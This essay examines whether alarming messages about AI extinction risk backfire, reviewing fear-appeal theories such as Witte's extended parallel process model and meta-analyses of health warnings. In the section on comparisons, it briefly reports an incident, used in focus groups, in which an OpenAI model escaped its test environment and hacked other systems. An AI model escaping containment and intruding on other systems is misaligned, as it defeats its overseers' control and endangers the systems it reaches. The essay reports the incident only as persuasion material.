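# When alarming messages about AI risk backfire: fatalism, dismissal and suspicion of hype

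## The reactions at issue and how a study can show them

Since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, researchers, company executives and campaigners have publicly warned that artificial intelligence could kill all or nearly all humans. In the best-known of these extinction warnings, a one-sentence statement published in 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Another round of warnings came in September 2026. Such warnings are *fear appeals*, messages that describe a serious threat in order to persuade people to act or to support something, in this case usually AI regulation.

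People who take the danger seriously disagree about whether stating it this bluntly helps. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks most advocates are far too timid. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. Speakers who sound ashamed of the worry invite others to treat it as shameful, and those who believe everyone may die but ask only for annual paperwork seem to be hiding something. His evidence is mostly anecdotes, along with advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly. Soares acknowledges that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. None of this shows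 much about how ordinary voters would react.

On the other side, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction sets off people's defences against thoughts of death, and that campaigners should start with jobs and children instead. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a technology founder's essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that the prospect of everyone dying leaves people feeling powerless. The founder makes an exception for work with politicians, and credits the campaign group ControlAI's team of three with persuading over a hundred parliamentarians by talking about catastrophe.

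Political events rarely settle whether alarming messages backfire. Soares describes arguing with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a vetoed California bill on safety reporting by AI companies. The friend concluded that the bill was slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it was too meek, so politicians took it for an ordinary attempt to regulate a budding industry. He concedes that the episode "didn't actually discriminate between our views". To discriminate between such views, a study has to specify which reaction it is testing for and what comparison it is making.

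### Four different reactions

The most serious charge against a message is that it *backfires*, meaning that it moves people away from the view or action it argues for, compared with people who did not see it. For example, a warning that calls for AI regulation has backfired if its readers end up less supportive of regulation than similar people who never read it, but not if they merely find it unpleasant.

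*Fatalism* is the belief that nothing people or governments do can change the outcome. A fatalist may fully accept the warning and doubt only that any remedy would work. This doubt is central to the extended parallel process model, a leading theory of fear appeals.

*Dismissal as science fiction* is a rejection of the danger itself as something that belongs in films. It is easy to misread. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast about killer robots annihilating humanity, some of Soares's friends thought Cruz was sneering, but Soares thought he was starting to think about the problem. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which participants rated messages about AI risk as they heard them. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001* and *Star Trek* in the round where they found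 catastrophe more plausible. A researcher who counted film references as dismissals would have wrongly concluded that participants were more dismissive in that round.

*Hype-suspicion* is the belief that the motive for a warning is to make AI products look powerful, or to serve the company in some other way. Campaigners can also come under suspicion. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, an open letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for sincere fear of extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will work. A poll question about trust in AI companies would miss this related complaint.

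These reactions don't always occur together. Trippenbach and colleagues sorted survey respondents in five countries into twenty groups by attitude. Members of one group, the World Guardians, tend to mistrust AI developers and are the most likely to think there is too little regulation of AI (60% do). *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy institute AIPI, shows a similar pattern among American voters, who prefer government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Neither figure directly measures suspicion of hype, but a person who thinks a chief executive is exaggerating to sell his product has no obvious reason to oppose regulation of his company.

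People can believe AI is dangerous without considering it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% said human extinction from AI was likely and only 6% named AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction possible without ranking AI as important. For these voters, AI has low *salience*, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think most important. Some of them may be fatalists, but Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their lives.

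Engagious found that participants backed six specific safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some liberals backed the rules but doubted that anyone would enforce them ("Who's regulating the regulators?", one woman asked), which is a step towards fatalism without a loss of support. People can also openly disagree with a warning without having any of the four reactions. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* follows up a US survey in which 26% disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Their most common theme, raised in 36% of cases, was that other priorities, particularly climate change, mattered more.

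### What the comparison has to be

To show backfire, a researcher must know what people would have thought without the message. The usual tool is a *survey experiment*, in which the researcher randomly assigns respondents to read different texts, then asks everyone the same questions. Those who read nothing, or something unrelated, form the *control group*. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average, and the researcher can attribute a later difference in their answers to the text.

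The Engagious focus groups had no control group. Between rounds, the firm replaced warnings by AI executives, which had left conservatives unmoved, with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Participants then found catastrophe much more believable. The incident may well be the reason, but Engagious also swapped another argument and added an acknowledgement that the subject sounds like Hollywood, so we can't tell how much each change mattered.

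Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into a *standardised effect size*. The most common one, written *d*, is

d = (average in the group that saw the message − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, then d = 0.1 is a difference of 2.5 points and d = 0.4 is one of 10 points. When a higher score means more support, a negative d points to backfire.

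A *null effect*, by contrast, means that the study detects no difference in either direction. How much that rules out depends on the precision of the estimate. Chan and Albarracín pooled 75 studies of attempts to correct false beliefs about science, reported an average effect of d = 0.11, and concluded that the attempts had mostly failed. Their 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from −0.04 to 0.26. That range includes zero and a useful gain, but no more than a very small average backfire. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) disputed the null result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín pointed out that their original article had separately reported the effect of correction, at d = 0.39. Readers of the same meta-analysis could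 therefore conclude that there was no effect or a moderate one, depending on which figure they used.

A message also hasn't backfired just because another message does better. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of eighteen, and asked which was the most and which the least compelling. Messages about extinction came last of six themes. But everyone saw messages, so the test has no control group, and its scores are only relative. A score of zero means that people picked a message as best about as often as worst. A message could rank last and still have raised support among everyone who read it. The ranking therefore cannot support the paper's suggestion that a movement built on catastrophic risk might be "even counterproductive". It does give a campaigner with room for only one message a reason to choose one that isn't about extinction.

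A message can also achieve its aim and still do some harm. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of work on health misinformation, cites experiments in which fact-checks and media-literacy tips made people more suspicious of all information, including true information. An extinction warning might likewise increase fatalism as well as support for regulation. Calling that backfire would confuse the two outcomes, and a researcher who asked only about regulation would miss the increase in fatalism.

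Explaining a reaction takes more evidence than detecting it. A *mediator* is a step on the path from message to outcome. For example, a warning might make readers feel helpless, and helplessness might then lower their support. Measuring helplessness and support together is not enough to show that one causes the other, because people who feel helpless may differ from others in many ways that the researcher did not assign at random. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their account of death-avoidance is inferred from other fields and has not been directly tested in an experiment on AI messages.

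An average can also hide a backfire among some readers. Suppose 60% of the control group support regulation. Among three quarters of the people who read a warning, support is 8 points higher, at 68%. Among the remaining quarter, say those who distrust government, it is 8 points lower, at 52%. Average support among readers is then 0.75 × 68 + 0.25 × 52 = 64%, so the researcher correctly reports a gain of 4 points even though the warning backfired with a quarter of readers.

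A backfire among the distrustful quarter of readers is hard to detect. Nobody can both read the warning and go without it, so the researcher has to compare distrustful readers with distrustful people in the control group. With 1,000 people in each group, that comparison has only 250 on each side, and chance alone can shift the gap by almost 9 percentage points either way, so a real fall of 8 points could be mistaken for noise. But a researcher who searches twenty subgroups for a backfire has a fair chance of finding one that does not exist.

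### The backfire effect in research on corrections

Much of the popular belief in backfire comes from research on correcting false claims. In 2005 and 2006, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran five experiments with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Students read a mock news article containing a politician's dubious claim, and some versions included a correction. Backfire appeared in two of the five experiments. In the most famous case, conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. After the study was published in 2010, journalists and others treated the result as a general law that facts don't change people's minds or even strengthen their false beliefs. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, rejects that reading of his own study and calls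 such effects "extremely rare in practice".

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter made the largest attempt to reproduce the finding. According to *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020), Wood and Porter ran five experiments with over 10,000 people. They chose 52 issues where theory suggested backfire was most likely, and found no backfire on any of them.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues suspect that many of the earlier positive results were artefacts of measurement. Of the backfire effects they reviewed, 81% came from studies that measured belief with a single question, which is a noisy measure. Noise produces *regression to the mean*, in which people who give an extreme answer once, partly by accident, tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever they read in between. In one vaccine experiment, the participants most in favour of vaccines seemed to become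 less favourable after a pro-vaccine message, which the experimenters attributed to regression to the mean. The subgroups that showed backfire also varied between studies, from Republicans in one to politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin in another. By 2020 the practical advice had shifted, and in *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, Cook and BaerbelW (2020) told readers not to avoid correcting errors for fear of backfire.

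Similar doubts apply to messages other than corrections. The replication study *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* found some sign that an environmental message had lowered left-wing participants' intentions to act. The researchers' possible explanations included measurement error and participants' guesses about the study's purpose.

A message that doesn't backfire can still fail to have a lasting effect. Nyhan stresses that the effects of corrections often fade. For example, belief that Barack Obama was born in the United States rose when he released his birth certificate in April 2011 but had fallen back to its earlier level by 2012.

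These studies also leave most questions about fear open. A correction tells people that a claim is false, whereas an extinction warning asks them to accept a terrifying claim as true and then support a remedy. One experiment did test both corrections and frightening images. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) repeated a study of 120 people in which a list of vaccine myths and facts and a set of frightening photographs had both appeared to backfire. The new experiment used 380 people in Britain, a control group, a baseline measurement and several questions per outcome. Some participants saw pictures of unvaccinated children with measles, mumps and rubella. False beliefs about vaccines did not rise in any condition, either immediately or a week later, but with about 76 people per condition the experiment could have missed a small backfire. The comparison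 with extinction warnings is also limited, because a parent who sees those photographs can book a vaccination, while a reader of an extinction warning can do little except press others to act.

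## How theory says frightening messages work

According to the *extended parallel process model*, a frightened person's response depends on whether she sees a useful step she can take, such as booking a vaccination. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the model to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), she argued that fear itself leads people to reject a message, while their judgements about the danger and the remedy can lead them to accept it. The common complaint that talk of extinction makes people feel powerless is close to a restatement of her model.

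### Witte's model, step by step

According to Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), a typical fear appeal describes a threat and then recommends a response. The reader makes up to two judgements about the appeal.

The first concerns *perceived threat*, which is how severe the danger seems to the reader and how likely she thinks it is to affect her. If either seems low, she stops there and does nothing. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US federal health authorities said that 80 million households should test for it. Although the test was simple and cheap, few people responded, because most underestimated the danger and assumed that their own homes had less radon than average.

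If the threat seems high, the reader becomes afraid and asks whether anything can be done. This second judgement, *perceived efficacy*, also has two parts. *Response efficacy* is the belief that the remedy would work, and *self-efficacy* is the belief that one can carry it out. *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change* (Ferrara, Roberto and Witte, 2012) illustrates both with a musical written to persuade women in rural Bangladesh to attend free breast cancer screening. A woman in the audience has to believe that screening reduces the danger and that she can find the time to go. If she doubts either, her perceived efficacy is low. When a message offers no remedy, people judge efficacy from past experience and what they already believe.

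If the reader judges efficacy to be greater than the threat, she turns to *danger control*, which means thinking about the problem and trying to reduce it. If she judges the threat to be greater, she turns to *fear control* and tries to reduce her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, deny or play down the danger, or call the message manipulative.

Some of these reactions closely resemble dismissal and suspicion of hype. *Perceived threat and fear responses to e-cigarette warning label messages*, a focus-group study, counted attacks on the credibility of a warning's source as fear control. By that standard, a person who says AI companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products is managing her fear. But she may simply have noticed the companies' profit motive, and a researcher can't tell which explanation is right from her remark alone.

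Witte calls the level at which threat begins to outweigh efficacy the *critical point*. Someone with great confidence in the remedy never reaches it, so a more frightening message makes them more willing to act. Someone with no confidence reaches it at once. Someone with moderate confidence becomes more willing to act as the threat grows, until they reach the critical point and give up.

Fear control and backfire are therefore different. A person who already thinks AI regulation is hopeless has little willingness to act, so a darker warning mostly can't reduce it further. Ferrara and colleagues' summary of the model also implies that frightened people who see no remedy should end up with about the same attitudes and intentions as people who were never frightened. Backfire in the strict sense should occur among people with moderate confidence. Someone who has been writing to her representative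 about AI may stop if a bleaker message convinces her that the problem is insurmountable.

Witte therefore recommends that messages for people already in fear control leave out the threat and discuss only the remedy. People in danger control should hear about both, she advises, so that they stay motivated.

### What the earlier theories predicted

*Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* (Demirtaş-Madran, 2021) describes one of the oldest accounts, by the psychologist Irving Janis, in which persuasion rises with fear up to an optimum and then falls, because very frightened people ignore or reject the message. If Janis was right, a warning that is too frightening would work better if it were milder. In Witte's account, however, no warning is too frightening as long as the remedy is convincing enough.

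Witte took the distinction between danger control and fear control from Howard Leventhal, who proposed around 1970 that the two processes run in parallel. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung might think about quitting while also wanting to look away. Leventhal did not specify precisely when one process would dominate, which Witte tried to do by comparing efficacy with threat.

Her other main source, *protection motivation theory*, gives fear a much smaller role. Rogers (1975), in *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*, proposed that people respond to a frightening message by judging how bad an event would be, how probable it is, and how well the recommended action would work. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, gave 153 student smokers invented essays that varied these three factors and the students' confidence that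 they could control their smoking. That confidence, called self-efficacy, directly affected their intention to stop, so Maddux and Rogers added it to the theory.

*Protection motivation theory and health behaviour* (Balla and Hagger, 2024) describes the current version of the theory, which also includes the drawbacks of the remedy and the rewards of carrying on as before. "Protection motivation" is the result of weighing all these factors, and amounts to an intention to act.

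Rogers and Witte both expect a reader who sees a grave danger and a good remedy to accept the message. If she sees no remedy, she has little motivation to protect herself in Rogers's original theory. In Witte's model she is also motivated to defend herself against the message, and more strongly as the threat increases. Later versions of Rogers's theory are closer to Witte's model because they include avoidance and denial. But Balla and Hagger report that few researchers have tested whether these reactions weaken the intention to act, and that most have not tested whether the effect of threat depends on efficacy.

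A simpler alternative to Witte's model is the additive model, in which threat and efficacy each increase persuasion regardless of the other. Under the additive model, an extinction warning that offers no remedy should still win some support because it raises perceived threat, whereas Witte's model predicts it will win none. A 2000 meta-analysis by Witte and Mike Allen found that the additive model fitted the health evidence somewhat better.

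### Scoring a reader

Witte also devised a score, the *discriminating value*, to tell campaigners which process dominates in a given person:

discriminating value = z(efficacy) − z(threat)

Here z is a standardised score, calculated as (the person's score − the sample average) ÷ the sample's standard deviation. A positive value indicates danger control, a negative value indicates fear control, and zero is the critical point.

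The standardising step is easy to miss because Witte's worked examples leave it out. In one, a person's answers about AIDS add up to 22 for threat and 7 for efficacy, giving a score of −15. In the other, threat is still 22 but efficacy is 23, giving +1. But she standardised both measures first in the two pilot studies where she tried the score on real data.

Two invented readers of an AI warning, Ana and Ben, answer on scales from 1 to 7. Ana scores 6 for threat and 2 for efficacy, while Ben scores 6 for both. Subtracting the raw threat score from the raw efficacy score gives Ana 2 − 6 = −4, which indicates fear control, and Ben 6 − 6 = 0, which is exactly the critical point.

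Now suppose that the whole sample averages 5 for threat, with a standard deviation of 1, and 3 for efficacy, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then

Ana: (2 − 3)/1.5 − (6 − 5)/1 = −0.67 − 1 = −1.67

Ben: (6 − 3)/1.5 − (6 − 5)/1 = 2 − 1 = +1

Ana is still in fear control, and Ben is now clearly in danger control. But if Ben had given the same answers in a more confident sample, with an average efficacy of 6, his score would have been 0 − 1 = −1, which would have put him in fear control.

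A standardised score therefore shows where a person stands relative to the rest of the sample. The average is always zero, so roughly half of a typical sample will fall on each side, however frightened or hopeful the group is as a whole. In Witte's pilots, the groups split 20 to 19, then 78 to 67. A campaigner can't use such a score to find out whether most of the public is in fear control about AI.

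The pilot studies only weakly supported the score. Students read a message about preventing AIDS, and those with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms than the others in both studies, averaging 5.59 against 5.08 in the larger one. But they did not reliably differ from the other students in their intentions to use condoms or in the behaviour they reported six weeks later. Witte called the results preliminary.

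Raw scores have a different problem. In *Using the risk behaviour diagnosis scale to understand Australian Aboriginal smoking*, Gould, Watt and colleagues (2014) studied 121 smokers in New South Wales. They subtracted unstandardised threat totals from efficacy totals, counted zero as negative, and found that 84% of the smokers had negative scores. In theory, these smokers should have been in fear control, with little intention to quit, but they were more likely to intend to quit than the smokers with positive scores. Gould and colleagues explain that perceived threat was very high in this group compared with perceived efficacy, so almost everyone scored below zero.

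They also cite an objection from the researcher Lucy Popova that subtraction hides how high or low the two scores are. Ben's scores of 6 and 6 give the same raw result as scores of 2 and 2, although Ben is alarmed and confident and a reader with the lower scores is neither. When Gould and colleagues instead sorted the smokers into four groups by high or low threat and high or low efficacy, the group that was high on both did show a strong intention to quit, as Witte would predict. A study of AI warnings would do better to report the two measures separately.

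### Pressure and death as other reasons to reject a warning

In Witte's model, people reject a frightening message because they see no way to avoid the danger. Two other theories explain the rejection differently and imply different remedies.

*Psychological reactance*, which Jack Brehm described in 1966, is the motivation to restore a freedom that people feel someone is taking away, often by doing what they were told not to do. Witte treats reactance as a form of fear control, which requires high threat and low efficacy. Brehm's version requires neither, so a reader may consider the danger from AI slight, believe that a proposed law would work, and still resent being told that she must support it.

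Of the theories discussed here, reactance gives the most direct reason to expect backfire. Demirtaş-Madran mentions a "forbidden fruit effect", in which a warning increases the risky behaviour it was meant to prevent. Reactance is also a reason to doubt the usual advice to add a concrete solution. According to Witte, a specific and workable remedy should make people less likely to reject the message. But a call to ban the training of larger models is more specific than a call for caution, and someone who relies on AI at work may feel more restricted by it. If reactance is the problem, softer wording and some choice should help more than further evidence that the ban would work.

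However, people who are irritated by a message don't always reject its advice. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) cites a four-country study of cigarette warnings in which smokers with stronger reactance were slightly more likely to try to quit. The same may be true of readers who find an extinction warning manipulative.

*Terror management theory* is based on the idea that people must control the terror that awareness of death could cause. Demirtaş-Madran describes two kinds of defence. While thoughts of death are conscious, people push them away by denying that they are vulnerable or by taking steps to live longer. Once the thoughts recede to the edge of awareness, people protect themselves less directly, by holding on to their cultural worldview and self-esteem, which give them a sense of being valued members of a meaningful world.

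Terror management theory makes at least two predictions that Witte's model does not. The first is that mentioning death matters in itself. If a warning about mass unemployment and a warning about extinction frighten people equally and leave them feeling equally helpless, Witte's model predicts that both will lead to fear control, whereas terror management theory predicts that only the extinction warning will set off defences against death. Trippenbach and colleagues' case against extinction messages relies on terror management theory.

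The other prediction is that people will move in different directions depending on what they already value. Someone who takes pride in technological progress may defend it more fiercely after reading about extinction, while someone who values caution may support regulation more strongly. Averaging their responses would hide both shifts. The retreat into one's worldview should appear after a delay, so a survey taken immediately after the message could also miss it.

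Demirtaş-Madran finds a sign of this retreat in the COVID-19 pandemic, when people's politics correlated strongly with how seriously they took the virus. This is weak evidence, because politicians and news outlets were also giving their followers different accounts of the danger. Extinction is also an awkward case for the theory, because a person's culture comforts her by outliving her, which it can't do if everyone dies. It isn't obvious whether that should make people cling harder to their worldview or make the defence fail.

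### When the remedy is a law

Witte's model grew out of research on topics such as condom use and smoking, where frightened people can carry out the remedy themselves. The remedies proposed for catastrophic AI risk are mostly laws and treaties, which only governments can adopt.

Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, applied parts of the model to AI in a questionnaire that they tested on 891 people in Germany. They kept perceived threat separate from fear because a person may judge that an AI system could harm her without feeling afraid of it. The two were correlated in their data, but they asked about AI decisions that affect individuals, such as loans, hiring and medical treatment, and not about extinction. The distinction is still useful for reading polls on AI, because a respondent who says AI is dangerous has reported a threat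 and may not be frightened enough for fear control to be an issue.

Self-efficacy is the part of the model that fits AI risk worst. Writing to a politician is easy, so self-efficacy for that act may be high, but one letter will hardly change the danger. *Collective efficacy*, the belief that a group acting together can achieve its aim, matters more. Ferrara and colleagues describe an extension of the model that includes it, based on interviews with 400 people living near a mission hospital in Namibia about caring for people with HIV and adopting children orphaned by AIDS. They argued that people's confidence in their own ability may not be enough if they doubt that their community can mobilise the resources. Among people who did not feel threatened by HIV, those who saw both stigma and an ability to mobilise resources in their groups were more likely to believe that they and their groups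 would adopt orphans.

Even collective efficacy is only part of what a reader needs to believe to have confidence in an AI treaty. She has to believe that enough people can get governments to agree to one, that governments will enforce it competently, and that enforcing it will prevent the danger. The second belief depends on trust in institutions, which the model leaves out. If she gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the previous one succeeds, her overall confidence is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. A campaigner who adds detail about how a treaty would work addresses only the third step, whereas the woman in the Engagious focus group who asked who was regulating the regulators had doubts about the second.

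Witte discusses how public agencies' conduct affects people's sense of control. After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear sites, an average of 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. In another of her examples, a health department that was testing private wells for contamination told residents about each step in advance. The discussion then stayed on the risk rather than turning to how the department was treating people. Both cases suggest that a public body can raise perceived efficacy by explaining what it will do, even when individuals can do little themselves.

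Some of the model's predictions should hold in politics too. It predicts that people who think the danger is slight or remote will ignore the message, however good the proposed law is. Its prediction is less clear for the voters in Jain's poll who think extinction is possible but don't rank AI as important. They could be indifferent or hopeless, and a researcher would have to measure their perceived efficacy to tell which. In Witte's early tests, nearly all the students rated AIDS as extremely serious, so she had to ask them to rank it against other ways of dying, such as drowning or being buried alive in sand. People would presumably rate human extinction as extremely serious too, so differences in perceived threat would come mainly from how likely they think it is, and more vivid descriptions of the catastrophe would add little.

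The prediction that frightened people will do nothing if they doubt they can do anything effective is more plausible for campaigning than for opinions. A woman who thinks a health screening is useless has good reason to skip it, since it takes time and perhaps money. Telling a pollster that one supports AI regulation takes almost no effort, so even a person who expects regulation to fail may say yes. Such doubts should therefore reduce donations, letters and attendance at protests more than they reduce stated support.

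Fear may even increase support for government action, because handing the problem to an authority is one way to feel safer. Demirtaş-Madran cites research in which people who feared COVID-19 more were also more favourable to restrictions. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because in the pandemic governments could act quickly and visibly, for example by closing schools within days. Trust in government can also reduce pressure for action, since someone who is sure that the government has AI under control has less reason to worry or campaign.

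The model's classification of responses is a bigger problem. Witte counts angry protest by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as fear control, along with denial and avoidance. She also cites a grassroots activist who got involved because of her children and stayed because she was so angry. If the remedy is political, these people are doing what a campaigner would ask of them. Anger at the companies building AI has to count as danger control when it leads people to demand regulation. Only anger at the warning or the person giving it resembles the rejection Witte had in mind.

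Protection motivation theory has an advantage over Witte's model here because it includes the drawbacks of a remedy, which it calls response costs. A reader may accept that AI could kill everyone, believe that a treaty would prevent it, and still oppose the treaty because it would delay new medicines or because she enjoys using AI. Witte's model doesn't obviously account for her, since she is neither complacent nor helpless. A message that only raises perceived threat and efficacy would not address her objection. In the health studies that Balla and Hagger review, people who saw greater drawbacks in a remedy had a weaker intention to adopt it.

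### Whether the model can be proved wrong

Critics often say that almost any result can be made to fit Witte's model. Researchers can explain a frightening message's success by saying that efficacy exceeded threat, and its failure by saying that threat exceeded efficacy or was too low for people to respond at all. Witte expects the critical point, where threat begins to exceed efficacy, to vary with the topic, the population and the individual, so a researcher can always place it after seeing the results.

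In Witte's second pilot study, students who were supposedly in danger control dismissed the AIDS message as exaggerated or boring slightly more than the others did, the reverse of her prediction. The difference was small enough to be chance, but she suggested that people who are already protecting themselves may feel free to play a message down. Gould and colleagues found a significant link with fear control only among smokers who perceived low threat and low efficacy, but the theory predicts that this group will not respond at all. They concluded that these smokers must have perceived enough threat to cause fear, even though the study had classed it as low.

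An experiment in Namibia tested messages about HIV on 434 students, most of whom were already terrified of it because it was so widespread there. Messages that stressed the threat did not frighten them further, and messages about how well condoms work made little difference to their attitudes or intentions. Ferrara and colleagues describe these results as consistent with the model. But Witte's advice for very frightened people is to tell them about the remedy, and here that barely helped. The frightening messages did not backfire either. One possible defence of the model is that the messages about condoms were too weak, since students with more confidence in condoms did report using them more.

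Fear control is also hard to observe. Witte points out that people may avoid a threat without knowing it, so she checked her questionnaire against a memory test and a task in which participants listed their thoughts. The supposed signs of fear control don't always occur together, either. Moussaoui and colleagues tested an online health course on 230 people, mostly in Mexico. Participants with higher perceived efficacy were less inclined to avoid thinking about the subject but more inclined to deny the information. Since avoidance and denial are both supposed to be fear control, greater efficacy should have reduced both.

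The best reply to the criticism is that the model becomes testable once researchers define its terms in advance. They can then randomly assign people to messages with high or low threat and high or low efficacy. Witte predicts that only the combination of high threat and high efficacy will outperform the others, while the additive model predicts gains from raising either one alone. The additive model did better in Witte and Allen's own meta-analysis, which shows that her prediction can fail. They also warned that a researcher can't easily tell danger control from fear control without measuring or manipulating perceived efficacy.

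Another defence is that the model remains useful even if its details are wrong. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that tests have not clearly proved it, but they say scholars agree that perceived threat and the perceived ability to cope are central to persuasion. That is a much weaker claim, and it is also part of Rogers's theory and the additive model. Paul Mongeau is more critical. Moussaoui and colleagues report his view that no existing explanation of fear appeals fits all the evidence, and that little has changed since he and Franklin Boster concluded the same in 1984.

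The model is therefore a poor guide to why a particular AI warning campaign failed. Someone who blames a failure on fear control, without having measured how threatened or how capable the audience felt, could have used the model to explain a success just as easily. An experiment that randomly adds a credible remedy to some copies of an extinction warning, and measures fatalism as well as support, could show that the model is wrong.

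## What experiments on health warnings found

Researchers have mostly tested these theories on health warnings. In a typical experiment, some students read an alarming text about smoking or HIV, others read a milder text or none, and everyone then reports their attitudes and intentions. Many of these experiments are small and their results conflict, so both sides of the dispute over fear rely on meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones.

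### The average effect

In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Allen found that stronger fear appeals persuaded people more than weaker ones. Information about the remedy also helped. Its effect ranged from d = 0.23 to d = 0.35, depending on the outcome and the kind of information, and each estimate was based on 8 to 24 studies. Strong fear appeals that offered a weak remedy produced the most defensive reactions.

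In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) analysed a much larger collection, with 248 samples from 127 papers and 27,372 participants. They compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and averaged each study's results for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The frightening messages moved people in the recommended direction by d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

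An average effect of 0.29 multiplies the odds of a yes-or-no outcome by about 1.7, according to the conversion that Tannenbaum and colleagues use. If 20 people in 100 would have booked a vaccination anyway, about 30 would do so after the frightening message. Dolores Albarracín, a member of the team, called the effect small in PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all*, but also said that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change". An average of 0.29 does not support that claim.

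Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, counted only intentions and behaviour and found nearly the same average, d = 0.31, from 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. Most of their comparisons came from studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues had already collected, and the newer search added only 15, so the result isn't independent confirmation.

Making a message more frightening helps only up to a point. In 21 samples that included at least three levels of fear, Tannenbaum and colleagues found almost no difference between the highest level and the middle one (d = −0.05). They suggest that beyond some level, more fear neither helps nor harms. But the confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so the data are also compatible with a moderate loss from the most frightening messages. Bigsby and Albarracín add that experiments of this kind may not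 be able to test Janis's idea that persuasion first rises with fear and then falls. The relationship looks like a straight line when researchers compare different people, but a few recent studies that compared the same person at different levels of fear found a curve.

### Whether a warning without a remedy backfires

Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish two versions of the claim that a frightening message needs a remedy. In the strong version, a message without one backfires. In the weak version, it only persuades less. Messages with a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43 (92 samples), compared with 0.21 for messages without one (154 samples). Because the second figure is clearly above zero, they rejected the strong version and accepted the weak one.

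Bigsby and Albarracín analyzed the two kinds of efficacy separately. Frightening messages that said the remedy works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that said nothing about whether it works. Statements about self-efficacy, which tell people they are able to carry out the remedy, made no detectable difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without). This second result is less certain, because only one of the 84 papers they analyzed varied self-efficacy on its own.

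A message meant to reassure people may also fail to raise their confidence. Bigsby and Albarracín summarise a 2014 meta-analysis by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues, who sorted studies by whether people's confidence had actually risen. Studies that raised only the belief that the remedy works had an advantage of 0.38 over studies that did not. When both kinds of confidence rose, the advantage was 0.98. Each figure is based on only seven or eight studies.

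Some experimenters went further than leaving the remedy out and told people that it was unreliable. In one HIV study, the message said that people could become infected even while using a condom. Across 17 such comparisons, the frightening message still moved people towards the recommended behaviour, with an effect of 0.23, even though this is the kind of health warning one would most expect to backfire. Where messages said that the remedy was difficult to carry out, the effect was 0.09, which is compatible with zero. Bigsby and Albarracín treat these results cautiously. Few researchers run such studies, probably because many consider it unethical to undermine people's confidence, and the frightening texts may have been better written than the comparison texts.

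Warnings can also backfire in particular studies even when the average effect is above zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated that 85% of the variation between their samples reflected real differences rather than chance. Their average sample had about 110 people, so chance alone would produce a variance of about 4/110 = 0.036. By this rough calculation, the real differences would have a variance of 0.036 × 85/15 ≈ 0.2, or a standard deviation of about 0.45. If true effects follow a bell curve of that width around the average of 0.29, about a quarter of them are negative.

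Bigsby and Albarracín attributed only 23% of the variation in results to real differences between studies, which would leave almost no true backfires. But they appear to have calculated that share from a model that had already allowed for such differences, so the higher figure is probably the better guide. A few extreme results from tiny samples could have inflated the higher figure, though. Tannenbaum and colleagues write that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire, which leaves open the possibility that such circumstances exist but have not been identified.

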